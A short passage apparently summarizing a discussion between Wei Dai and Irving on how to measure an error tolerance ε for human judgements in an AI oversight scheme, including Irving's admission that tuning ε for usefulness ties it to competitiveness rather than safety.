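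Wei Dai also asked how to measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's judgements with. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers for some questions. For others, he suggested that developers might raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly. He acknowledged that ε would then depend on what keeps the system competitive rather than on what is safe.
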